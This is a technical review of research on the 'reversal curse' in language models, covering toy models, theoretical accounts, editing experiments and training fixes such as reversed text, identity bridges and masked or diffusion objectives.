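But generating candidate names and checking them would produce the same pattern. This method needs the fact in its forward order, so it would work mainly for encoded facts. It would help more with reverse questions than direct ones, and the checking would make answers more consistent. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether thinking reaches a stored reverse link or avoids the need for one. Reading the reasoning would be a better test, though the reasoning may not describe everything the model computes.

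### How verse numbers help GPT-4 go backwards

In the Bible test by Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-4 could use verse numbers to find the preceding verse, going from 9:5 to 9:4, for example, because web copies of the Bible put the numbers both before and after the text. It therefore didn't need a list of candidates, or to recall the preceding verse directly from the given one.

The verse number works like a page reference, so the model needs one lookup in each direction, however long the book is. The first verse of a chapter is slightly harder, because the model can't just subtract one and has to know how many verses the previous chapter has.

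Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for this reason. A similar method could work for people. Suppose a company assigns Anya the staff number 512. One page lists her birth date followed by 512, and another lists 512 followed by her name. A model trained on both pages could go from her birth date to the number, and from the number to her name.

The number would have to first appear on the page after the date, because otherwise the model could copy it, as it can copy a repeated name. Someone would also have to write these pages, and they could write "The person born on October 2, 1996 is Anya Briar Forger" instead.

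### When search or a database does better

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from the failure of inverse search that language models cannot serve as databases. A database can keep an index of birth dates, a sorted list in which each date points to the matching records. It can find a date by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 records and about 23 for 5 million. It then returns everyone born on that date, or reliably reports that there is no one.

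A model that checks candidates from memory gives no such guarantee. It may leave the right person off its list, so if it finds nobody, someone may still fit.

If the facts are in documents instead of records, a text search can serve much the same purpose. A search for "October 2, 1996" finds Anya's biography regardless of its word order, and the model can then read her name in the prompt.

A search or database is better when there are many possible answers, the user wants all the matches, or a wrong name would do harm. Answering from the model's memory makes more sense when there are only a few plausible candidates and the model knows them well, or when the description is too vague to match the wording of any document. A search can also supply candidates for the model to check.

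Thinking also takes computation, but Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking. A system that saves computation by answering easy questions immediately would need to recognise which questions require thinking.

### Backward recall in people

Lin and colleagues cite a 1995 paper in which the psychologists Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that forward and backward recall use different retrieval processes. A person who is asked which letter comes before Q may start reciting the alphabet a few letters earlier and stop at Q. They are searching forward and checking each letter, much as a model does when it recites a chapter to find an earlier sentence.

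Calderon and colleagues compare their results with two effects in human memory. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it, and often finds it after thinking about related things. In the feeling of knowing, people who cannot recall an answer predict that they would recognise it. The researchers stress that they do not claim models work the way human memory does.

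The second comparison has the same weakness as the multiple-choice results. Someone who picks Love and Money from a list of bands may do it by remembering who played in each one, without any link in memory from Bobby Paterson to the band.

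## Why learning "A then B" does not teach "B then A"

The experiments so far show when inverse search fails, but not why. A very small language model can help explain the failure because it fails in the same way, and its training is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A model with sixteen scores

Suppose a language has only four tokens: Anya, Sabrina, October and September. The model predicts the next token from the current one, using a table of scores. Θ(i, j) is the score for token j when the model has just read token i, so each row belongs to a token the model reads and each column to a token it might predict. To turn a row into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total:

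P(j | i) = exp Θ(i, j) / Σₖ exp Θ(i, k)

All the scores start at zero, so every probability is 25%. The training text is "Anya October". Training reduces the loss, −log P(October | Anya), and this expression contains only scores from the Anya row. Its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each score, is therefore:

- P(October | Anya) − 1 for the score Θ(Anya, October)
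- the token's current probability for each of the other three scores in the Anya row
- zero for all 12 scores in the other rows

Each training step moves the scores against the gradient. With a step size of 1, the first step raises Θ(Anya, October) from 0 to 0.75 and lowers the other scores in Anya's row to −0.25. This raises P(October | Anya) from 25% to 47.5%. After ten steps, the probability is 92%. Ten steps on "Sabrina September" change Sabrina's row in the same way. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

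| Token just read | Anya next | Sabrina next | October next | September next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anya | 2.6% | 2.6% | 92.1% | 2.6% |
| Sabrina | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 92.1% |
| October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| September | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

After October, the model gives Anya a probability of 25%, the same as before training. More training steps would push the 92% towards 100% without changing the 25%. Adding thousands of other people in both orders would not help, because that would train only their rows. If the text continued after the month, as a biography does, training would make the October row favour whatever word came next, and Anya's probability would fall below 25%.

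### What the forward probabilities imply

The table does contain the answer, because the October column shows that October is far more likely after Anya than after Sabrina. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for the name:

P(Anya | October) = P(October | Anya) × P(Anya) / Σₙ P(October | n) × P(n)

The sum in the denominator covers every name n. If the two names are equally common, the model's forward probabilities imply 0.921 / (0.921 + 0.026), or about 97%, for Anya, while its direct answer is 25%.

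The rule still works with many more names. Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset has 100,000 invented people and 67,200 possible birth dates. Suppose a model gives each person's true date a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining dates. Each wrong name then adds about 0.00000015 to the sum, and together they add about 0.015. If nobody else shares Anya's birthday, Bayes' rule gives her name a probability of 98.5%. Even if the model gave the true dates only 50%, her name would still get about 40%. A model that recalls dates this well but scores near zero on inverse search therefore has the information it needs.

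However, using that information takes a lot of computation. When a model reads a question about a date, it calculates one prediction. To apply Bayes' rule, it would need P(date | n) for all 100,000 names, and each of these ordinarily takes a separate pass with that name in the prompt. To choose the most likely name, it could skip the sum in the denominator, which is the same for every name, but it would still have to compare all the candidates. A reasoning model can do this for a short list by generating candidates and checking them.

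In the sixteen-score model, a programmer could find the name for a date by reading down a column instead of across a row. A transformer doesn't store its facts in a table like this. They are spread over the weights of many layers, and training has made them retrievable from the name. The model would need a separate way to retrieve the name from the date, and its loss on name-first text is the same whether or not it has one.

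### Theorems about asymmetric weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved versions of the toy result for somewhat more realistic models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In their bilinear model, each token has a vector, and the score for y after x is xᵀΘy, where all tokens share the matrix Θ. If every vector is one-hot (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), the model is equivalent to the table above. With other vectors, training on one pair can change the scores of other pairs, so training on "A then B" could in principle improve the score for "B then A".

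Their theorems show that it hardly does, under these conditions:

- Each token's vector is random and stays fixed during training. It has so many dimensions that the vectors of different tokens are almost perpendicular.
- Every sequence has two tokens.
- The training set has one pair in a single order and all the other pairs in both orders.
- Θ starts near zero, or at pretrained values that give the right answers roughly the probability of a random guess.

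When each loss is measured as a fraction of its starting value, the loss on the missing reversal then never falls below the training loss raised to the power ε. With enough dimensions, ε can be arbitrarily small. If ε is 0.01, the training loss can fall to a millionth of its starting value while the reverse loss is still at least 87% of its own starting value. In a second theorem, with m tokens, the training loss falls below any chosen level while the reverse answer still has a probability of less than 2/m, which is twice the chance level.

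Zhu and colleagues then analyse a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the last token cannot attend to itself. The probability of the trained answers approaches 1, while the probability of the missing reversals never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens. As in the toy model, this happens because training never updates the row for B.

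The last token in these prompts is the arrow, so a model that cannot attend to it makes the same prediction for "A →" and "A ←". It therefore cannot learn from other pairs that the two arrows are inverses. Because the theorem rules out reversal only in a model that could not learn this rule, it is weaker evidence about full-size transformers.

The researchers also trained a 24-layer GPT-2 model, still on three-token sentences with one token per entity. The training set contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. On the 60 missing reversals, the model did no better than a uniform guess. The researchers then measured the score the model gave each entity when given only its partner. These scores were large for every order in the training set and close to zero for the missing ones.

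Forcing the scores to be symmetric would not be a practical fix. Zhu and colleagues point out that a symmetric loss would also train a model that has read "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". The constraint would have to be specific to each relation, and a language has too many relations to write in by hand.

Other researchers objected that the analysis treats the weight matrix as a single block, whereas a transformer's output depends on a product of separate matrices. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a one-layer transformer with two such matrices. They fix the attention so that the entity and the relation get equal weight, give each entity a one-hot vector, and give the inverse relation the negative of the forward relation's vector. Among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent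 tends towards one whose product matrix has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).

If the training data has only forward facts and this smallest solution is unique, the right name gets exactly the same score as every other name on the reverse question. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But the same small transformer can reverse facts if the training text also has sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", so the failure depends on the training data as well as the network.

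### The factorization curse

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* was the first paper to put part of the blame on the training objective, according to its authors. Kitouni and colleagues developed that idea into a general account. Formally, a model has the curse if its predictions multiply to different totals in two orders of the tokens:

∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | tokens before it in order σ) ≠ ∏ₜ p(x_σ₀(t) | tokens before it in order σ₀)

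Here σ₀ is the training order and σ is the other one. The sixteen-score model fits the definition. If it assigns Anya and October a 25% probability each as the first word, it gives "Anya, then October" a probability of 23%, but "October, then Anya" only 6%. The two probabilities should be equal if both orders describe the same pair.

The definition makes no assumptions about the network. It allows a model to be perfect in one order and poor in another, but it doesn't prove that a model must fail. The testable claim is that models fail because they can retrieve a piece of text only from the kinds of context they were trained to predict it from.

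This predicts that also training on reversed text will help inverse search only if the reversal moves whole names and dates and keeps the words inside them in order. Reversing the text token by token would turn "Anya Briar Forger" into "Forger Briar Anya" and would put the date backwards too. A question gives the date and asks for the name, both in normal order, and neither the original text nor the reversed text trains the model to produce the name after the date in that form.

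Kitouni and colleagues tested this on made-up keys and values of two tokens each, and on biographies of 10,000 invented people:

| Training | Keys from values | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, plus every text reversed token by token | 0% | 0% |
| Filling in hidden tokens, with a random share hidden each time | 100% | 68% |

The models in the first two rows answered the forward questions with 100% accuracy. Reversing whole keys and values solved the first task, as expected from the account. Randomly hiding tokens sometimes hides an entire name but leaves the date visible, so the model then has to predict the name from the date.

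The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a released model, on Wikipedia passages. It answered 21% of the forward questions and about 5% of the backward ones, but its backward accuracy was already about 5% when fine-tuning began. They suggest that the model answered those backward questions correctly because its original training text had stated the facts in the other order.

The account does not explain why models do not learn to reverse facts from examples. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on facts about 50,000 people in both orders, and Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on 99% of its facts in both. Training did not require these models to apply the pattern to the remaining facts, but neural networks often generalise in ways that no single training example requires.

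### Binding two appearances of the same entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that transformers can learn the reversal rule when each entity is represented in the right way. They gave each entity and each relation its own trainable vector, so the model never had to read or spell a name. The training data covered six relations and their inverses, and stated every fact in both directions for sets of 2,500 to 100,000 entities. It stated facts about a separate set of entities in one direction only, and the model was tested on the reverse of those facts.

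The models were ordinary GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 18 layers. The researchers scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Even 0.81 means that the right entity ranked first among thousands of candidates in at least 62% of tests. The researchers report the best score each model reached at any point in a very long training run, which inflates the results but cannot turn a failure into 0.98.

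They then gave entities of the same kind two-token names, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on the missing reversals fell to 0.0%, whatever the model's depth and whether or not it used the same vectors for reading and producing tokens. The two experiments differ only in how the model receives and produces the entities, so the difficulty must come from the names.

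Wang and Sun propose two reasons, which they connect to the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain combines scattered information into a single object or concept. One is inconsistency. When a model reads "Anya Briar Forger", it represents her in its lower layers, but when it is about to produce her name, it represents her in its upper layers. If nothing links the two representations, what the model learns about Anya when her name is the answer does not carry over to when her name is the subject.

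Suppose a model represents "was born on" by adding a vector r, so that Anya's vector plus r gives the vector for her birth date. If it uses the same vectors for reading and predicting, the date's vector minus r gives Anya's, and the model only has to learn from examples about other people that the inverse relation means subtracting r. If it uses separate vectors, the subtraction doesn't give the vector it needs to predict Anya.

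The other reason is entanglement. A network cannot update its representation of an entity directly, only the weights that turn the name into that representation. Suppose that two names activate the neurons of a layer in patterns α and β, which produce the vectors a and b. Wang and Sun calculate that one training step with step size η changes the first vector by

Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α·β) g_b

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for the two vectors. If the patterns do not overlap, α·β is zero and each vector moves only as its own facts require. If two people are both called Anya, the patterns overlap, and what the model learns about one of them also shifts its representation of the other. The calculation covers one layer and ignores some connections and bias terms. The researchers argue that the effect builds up with depth.

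Building the missing properties into the model tests these ideas. One design predicts a vector for the answer instead of its tokens, and compares this with the vectors that the model forms when it reads names. This forces the model to represent an entity the same way whether it is reading the name or predicting it. The design reversed many facts that ordinary models could not, but did worse in deeper models and when names overlapped more. When each name token was shared by 20 entities, some of the deeper models scored near zero.

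Adding a memory layer that gives each distinct name almost its own slot improved performance by a large margin. Widening the model to about the same number of weights (61.1 million against 61.4 million) helped much less. The memory layer did not help ordinary models that still predicted tokens, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and entanglement a further one.

These results support the explanation, though the designs partly build in the solution. A memory layer with one slot per name is essentially the same as giving every entity its own vector, as in the earlier experiment. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to know in advance where the network represented entities, and that the memory layer would cause problems if one person had two names. The experiments also don't show directly that released models fail for this reason.

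### Measuring the influence of reversed text

The theories above rest on small models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) offers a rough check on large models trained on ordinary text. It estimates how much the probability of a given answer would change if a particular text had counted slightly more in training.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) reports that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order matters, the paper measures how much texts written about an invented country would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Completing this prompt is an inverse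 search if the training text puts his name first.

Texts that gave the office and then the name had a high influence even when the researchers reworded them. Putting the name first reduced the influence significantly. Some remained, but it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the phrase about the presidency from the name-first text, so it came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone. The name-first text made the name slightly more likely in general, not specifically as the answer to this question. The researchers found the same pattern for gleem, an invented substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

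Order also mattered for translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, the researchers report that swapping the two languages in the most influential texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. The one example they print with scores shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. A version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so most of the influence left after the swap probably had little to do with translation.

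Grosse and colleagues suggested a mechanism similar to the inconsistency that Wang and Sun described. The model processes the input words from the bottom layers upwards but works out the details of its predictions in the top layers. Unless the layers share weights, updating what the model stores about George Washington as a subject does not change what it stores about him as an answer.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change around the model's final weights, so they cannot detect an ability that emerges only through larger changes during training. The researchers say that models might still learn to generalise across word orders through such larger changes. Wang and Sun's successful models needed millions of steps, and the method could miss cases like this.

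### Editing a fact in one direction

Model editing targets a single fact, so it cleanly tests whether a change in one direction affects the other. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Hao-Xiang Xu, Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues made false edits such as "Paris is the capital of England", then asked the edited model for the capital of England. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B on edits whose reverse question has only one right answer.

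| Method | New fact in the edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| AlphaEdit (changes selected weights) | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE (puts the new fact in the prompt) | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

For the last column, the model had to say whether the capital of England is Paris. The question names both places, so a model can answer it by looking up Paris in the edited direction. This probably explains why scores are higher than for the open question, though most edits still failed.

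The reverse question is harder here than with invented people because the model already has an answer. Xu and colleagues kept only edits for which the original model knew the old reverse fact, in this case that the capital of England is London. Paris therefore has to become more probable than London. Even when the prompt included the new fact, most of the wrong answers were the old ones. But competition from the old answer doesn't fully explain the failures, because for most methods the probability of the new reverse answer stayed the same or fell, as it would in the toy model.

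The same problem may arise in models that can predict text in either direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between reverse predictions that the architecture allows and those that a question can elicit. A model edited to answer the forward question can still fail to answer the reverse question.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one exception. Training on a dataset of relational facts led models to develop a bilinear internal structure. These models could infer unseen reverse facts, and edits to a fact carried over to its reverse. Neither happened in models without this structure. In a typical bilinear structure, a matrix links one entity's vector to another's, and transposing the matrix gives the inverse relation, so an edit to an entity's vector would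 affect both directions.

### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict that ordinary models will fail at inverse search on facts they were trained on in only one order, so the basic experiments do not show which is right. The explanations make different predictions about less common cases.

| Test | Asymmetric weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Factorization curse (Kitouni and colleagues) | Binding (Wang and Sun) | Result |
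|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entity has one vector, and many other facts appear in both orders | Failure | Failure | Success | Success with 2,500 or more entities in both orders, failure with 280 |
| Entities have ordinary names, and many other facts appear in both orders | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Every text also appears reversed token by token, with names of several tokens | No prediction | Failure | No prediction | Failure |
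| Names overlap more, in a model that can reverse facts | No prediction | No prediction | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy |

The first row matters most because it counts against any claim that next-token prediction makes reversal impossible. The test entities in Wang and Sun's experiment had facts in only one direction, and training never required the model to answer the reverse question about them. It usually answered correctly anyway. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues remain true, but they assume fixed vectors or a score matrix that training can adjust one entry at a time. These assumptions exclude the mechanism that the successful models probably used.

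The 24-layer model that failed is harder to reconcile with this result, since it also had one token per entity. It trained on 280 entities in both orders, while Wang and Sun's smallest set had 2,500. The experiments also differed in training length and in how the model turned its final vector into a prediction. Varying these one at a time would show what a model needs in order to learn the rule.

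The factorization account is a better practical guide. It correctly predicts which kinds of training text and objective work for ordinary names, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found support for it on four benchmarks. They also found signs that the repaired models store the two directions separately, as one would expect if the training had added the reverse link without teaching the model that both directions express the same fact.

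Testing Wang and Sun's explanation on a large released model would require examining its internal representations. For many people, researchers could compare the model's representation of the person when it reads the name with its representation when it is about to produce the name. If Wang and Sun are right, the model should reverse facts better for people whose two representations are more similar. The comparison would need facts that appear in only one order in the training text, because a person often mentioned in both positions would probably have both more similar representations and more facts stated in both orders.

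## Changing the training data or the training objective

Developers can try to repair inverse search by changing the training text so that the attributes come before the name, or by changing the training objective so that the model has to predict the name from the text after it. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the text by moving the name to the end of the biographies, and Lampinen and colleagues did so by using reversals that a model wrote itself. Researchers have tried several versions of both approaches, and one recent change to the data works without reversing any facts.

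### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. The model reads both versions from left to right, and the reversed one is much like a second language to it. They tried four kinds of reversal: by token, by word, by word with names kept whole, and by random segments. The table shows three of them applied to Anya's sentence, with a slash for the marker that separates segments.

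| Kind of reversal | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. |
| By word | . 1996 , 2 October on born was Forger Briar Anya |
| By word, keeping names whole | . 1996 , 2 October on born was Anya Briar Forger |
| By random segments | 2, 1996. / on October / Anya Briar Forger was born |

In the last two rows, the model reads the date and then has to produce "Anya Briar Forger" in the normal order, as it must to answer a question about the date.

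A test with made-up names shows how much word order inside a name matters. The model was trained on every pair of names in one order and half of the pairs in the other order, then tested on the missing half. With ordinary training, it scored 0%. Adding word-reversed text raised the score to 95.8% for two-word names, but to only 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping names whole gave 100% at every length. Reversing the order of random segments also gave 100%, provided the maximum segment length was at least the length of the names.

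Golovneva and colleagues then used Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 biographies and mixed questions about half of the people into the training. The table gives accuracy on the full names of the held-out people.

| Training | All six attributes | Four attributes | Three attributes | Birth date only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus word reversal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
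| Plus reversal keeping names whole | 99.0% | 98.8% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus reversal by random segments | 99.8% | 98.5% | 80.7% | 0.0% |

Reverse training nearly solves the task when the question gives most of a person's attributes, and it does not harm forward retrieval. But it does not improve accuracy on questions that give only the birth date, where a model that remembered every biography perfectly would score about 52%. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on biographies that put the name last learns to predict the name from all the attributes together and cannot predict it from one alone.

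When asked only for the last name, however, the word-reversed models got 99.3% given all six attributes, because "Forger" comes first in "Forger Briar Anya". The models that kept names whole got 0.3% on the same question, because they had learned to produce "Forger" only after "Anya Briar".

Reverse training also works for fine-tuning. On invented celebrities whose names came before their descriptions, a Llama-2 7B model's inverse search accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% when reversal kept names whole, and to 99.0% when it kept random segments whole. The scoring was fairly lenient, since the name only had to appear in the first 64 tokens of the answer. When the training text put the description first and the question gave the name, keeping names whole barely helped (6.0%, against 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning), because this method still scrambled the descriptions. Keeping random segments whole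 raised accuracy to 70.0%.

Their pretraining experiment compared models with 1.4 billion parameters, all trained with the same amount of computation. The ordinary model trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. The reverse-trained models used only half of that text, because reading it in both directions doubles the computation. The researchers then gave each model the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the celebrity, counting a success if any of ten answers was right. The ordinary model scored 3.9%, the model trained with random-segment reversal 6.6%, and the model trained with a mixture of word reversal and name-preserving reversal 10.4%. They used name-preserving reversal for only 5% of the reversed text because finding the names takes extra computation.

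On nine standard benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49.4% and the reverse-trained models averaged between 47.6% and 48.8%. An ordinary model trained on the same half of the text scored 47.5%. So a developer with a fixed amount of computing loses a little general ability in exchange for better inverse search, while one with limited text seems to lose none.

All of these small models score low on real celebrities. The results show that reverse training during pretraining helps with real facts, but not how much it would help a large model.

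### The identity bridge

All of this still puts the attributes before the name somewhere in the training text. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid that. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 100 married couples with real first names that they had paired at random. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of statement, which they wrote as questions with answers:

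1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The data repeats this six times.)
2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

In the test, the model must name Bob's wife. No training example has Bob's name in the question and Alice's as the answer. A model fine-tuned only on "The husband of Alice is Bob" scored about 0%, while the model fine-tuned on all three statements scored about 50%. Random guessing among the 100 wives would score 1%. A second experiment with parents and children gave a similar result.

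The second and third statements add no information about who is married to whom. They seem to help because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the name Bob, so the model learns to treat them as the same thing. It has also learned that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. If "Bob" can stand in for "Alice's husband", then the wife of Bob is Alice.

Ma and colleagues' proof for a one-layer transformer gives another way to see this. As a simplified version, take a single couple, ignore the words for the relations, and write down four scores:

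| | After reading Alice | After reading Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Alice | 1 | g |
| Score for Bob | 1 | 1 |

The identity statements require the two 1s on the diagonal, and the fact about Alice's husband requires the 1 at the bottom left. The training data does not determine g, the score for the reverse fact, but gradient descent tends towards the table whose singular values have the smallest sum. That sum is about 2.24 if g is 0 and 2 if g is 1, so the model learns the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, only the bottom-left score has to be 1. The sum is then 1 if g is 0 and 2 if g is 1, so g stays at 0.

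This challenges the view that next-token models cannot learn a reversal unless the training text contains it. The model is a released one with a standard architecture and training objective, and the names are ordinary. Wang and Sun had also obtained reversals from ordinary transformers, but only by giving each entity its own vector.

The result depends on the wording, though. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second statement with the more obvious "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse facts, and on about 60% of the test questions it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. All the models learned to copy the name in the question within a few steps, and later training has to correct this.

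The length of the names matters even more. Reverse accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names such as Sophia, and about 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. "Anya Briar Forger" takes at least three tokens, so the method as it stands would probably do badly on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. This pattern fits well with Wang and Sun's account, which attributes the failure to how a model assembles an entity from the pieces of its name.

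Accuracy also depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It was 12% at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The researchers used the best value in their main experiments, so the 50% is probably somewhat optimistic. The method takes little compute, with eight short examples per fact instead of one. But someone has to know the inverse of each relation to write the second statement, and the method has not yet been tested on facts from ordinary documents.

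### Filling in hidden words

The other group of methods changes what the model has to predict. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Ang Lv and colleagues adapted Llama models, which normally see only earlier tokens, so that they could use the text on both sides during fine-tuning. They call the method BICO. For Anya's sentence, it works like this:

1. The method hides each token with a probability of 15%. Suppose it hides "Anya".
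2. It lets every position attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the model can use the date.
3. The model predicts "Anya", and only its predictions of hidden tokens count towards the loss.
4. On about half of the training steps, the model does ordinary next-token prediction instead. Without these steps, Llama had trouble ending its answers.

Llama has never attended to later tokens, so it has not learned to handle their distances. BICO therefore treats a later token as if it were the same distance behind. For example, it treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. After fine-tuning, the model attends only from left to right again.

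Lv and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the invented celebrities whose names came first. They also tested GLM, a family of models that Tsinghua researchers trained to fill in blanks in text.

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name | Name from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Filling in blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
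| GLM-10B | Filling in blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The two GLM models give the cleanest comparison, because the rows in each pair use the same data and starting model and differ only in the objective.

BICO helped much less in the opposite case, where the training text gives the description first and the question gives the name. It made the right description more probable but hardly changed the exact-match score. The gains on more practical tasks were also small. Accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5% on arithmetic problems that ask for a missing quantity, and from 63% to 69% on 100 phrases that the model had been trained to translate in the other direction.

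*Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that leaves the network architecture unchanged. Each training example contains a damaged copy of the text followed by the intact text, for example "____ was born on October 2, 1996" and then "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The model still reads from left to right, and only the second copy counts towards the loss. When the model predicts "Anya" in the second copy, it has already read the date in the first, so next-token prediction trains it to produce the name from the date. For each example, the method hides a random share of the tokens, between 5% and 95%.

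This masked fine-tuning is therefore similar to changing the training data. It needs no new attention code, but it makes the examples about twice as long, and the first half of each example adds computation without adding predictions to learn from.

### Language models that fill in text in any order

Masked diffusion models drop next-token prediction altogether. In training, the model is given a text with a random share of the tokens hidden and has to restore them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write an answer, it starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Shen Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a well-known example with 8 billion parameters.

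Nie and colleagues tested it on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems, following the poem test by Allen-Zhu and Li. Without fine-tuning, the models had to give either the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Previous line | Next line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 points |

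LLaDA's two scores are much closer together, but mostly because it did so much worse on the next line. Nie and colleagues call its lead on the previous line large, but its lead over Qwen is 4.4 points, or 22 pairs of lines, which is about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Its lead over GPT-4o is more convincing, at about 2.6 standard errors. Nobody knows how often each model's training text quoted these poems. The task also does not involve naming an entity, so the result is only loosely connected to inverse search.

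Better evidence comes from teaching a diffusion model new facts in one order. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, continued LLaDA's training on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" They asked about the same pairs in four ways:

| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Forward, in nearly the trained wording | 92.0% |
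| Whose child is A? | Forward, in different wording | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9% |

He and colleagues conclude that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse, but a score of 46.7% is far above the near-zero results of next-token models. The second row also shows that the model did as badly on a reworded forward question as on the worse of the two reverse ones, so the drop from 92% reflects unfamiliar wording as well as the change of direction.

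They also noticed that 27% of the model's errors involved fragments of names, and they attribute these errors to training that hides the pieces of a name separately. Their method hides whole names at once and adds 200 pairs stated in both orders, plus 200 examples that spell out the inverse relation. It raised the better reverse score from 46.7% to 49.8%, a small gain given that the data includes some reversed facts.

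Diffusion models also need more compute to run. A next-token model saves its intermediate results for the text so far, so it processes only one new token at a time. According to *Sangam* (2026), a paper on serving diffusion models efficiently, these models cannot directly reuse saved results in this way, because filling in one blank changes the intermediate results for every other position. Each step therefore processes the whole prompt and answer again.

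### Why practice with the date on the right helps when it is on the left

Jeon and colleagues set out to explain why training a model on "____ was born on October 2, 1996" often teaches it to complete "The person born on October 2, 1996 is ____". This is not obvious, because the date is to the right of the blank in the first sentence and to the left in the second.

They analyse a one-layer masked diffusion model. Its score for a word A at the blank in position i is a sum over the visible tokens:

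score(A) = Σₖ α(i, k) × Y(A, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, Y(A, xₖ) is how strongly that token counts as evidence for A, and α(i, k) is the share of attention the blank gives to position k. Suppose training raises the stored evidence Y(Anya, date) to 10. If the blank gives the date half of its attention in the trained sentence, the date adds 5 to Anya's score. If it gives the date only 30% in the reversed question, the same stored evidence still adds 3.

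This depends on how the network represents position. Many current models, including LLaDA, use RoPE, which affects how much attention a token receives but not what the token contributes once it has that attention. The stored evidence therefore doesn't depend on which side the date is on. Jeon and colleagues prove three things about this simplified model:

- Each training step on the first kind of sentence increases Y(A, B), whatever the amount of attention.
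- With RoPE, the attention scores in the two arrangements have a positive correlation on average. The lower bound is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens and the network sizes they checked.
- If training updates only the stored evidence, a small enough step on the forward sentence also reduces the loss on the reversed question.

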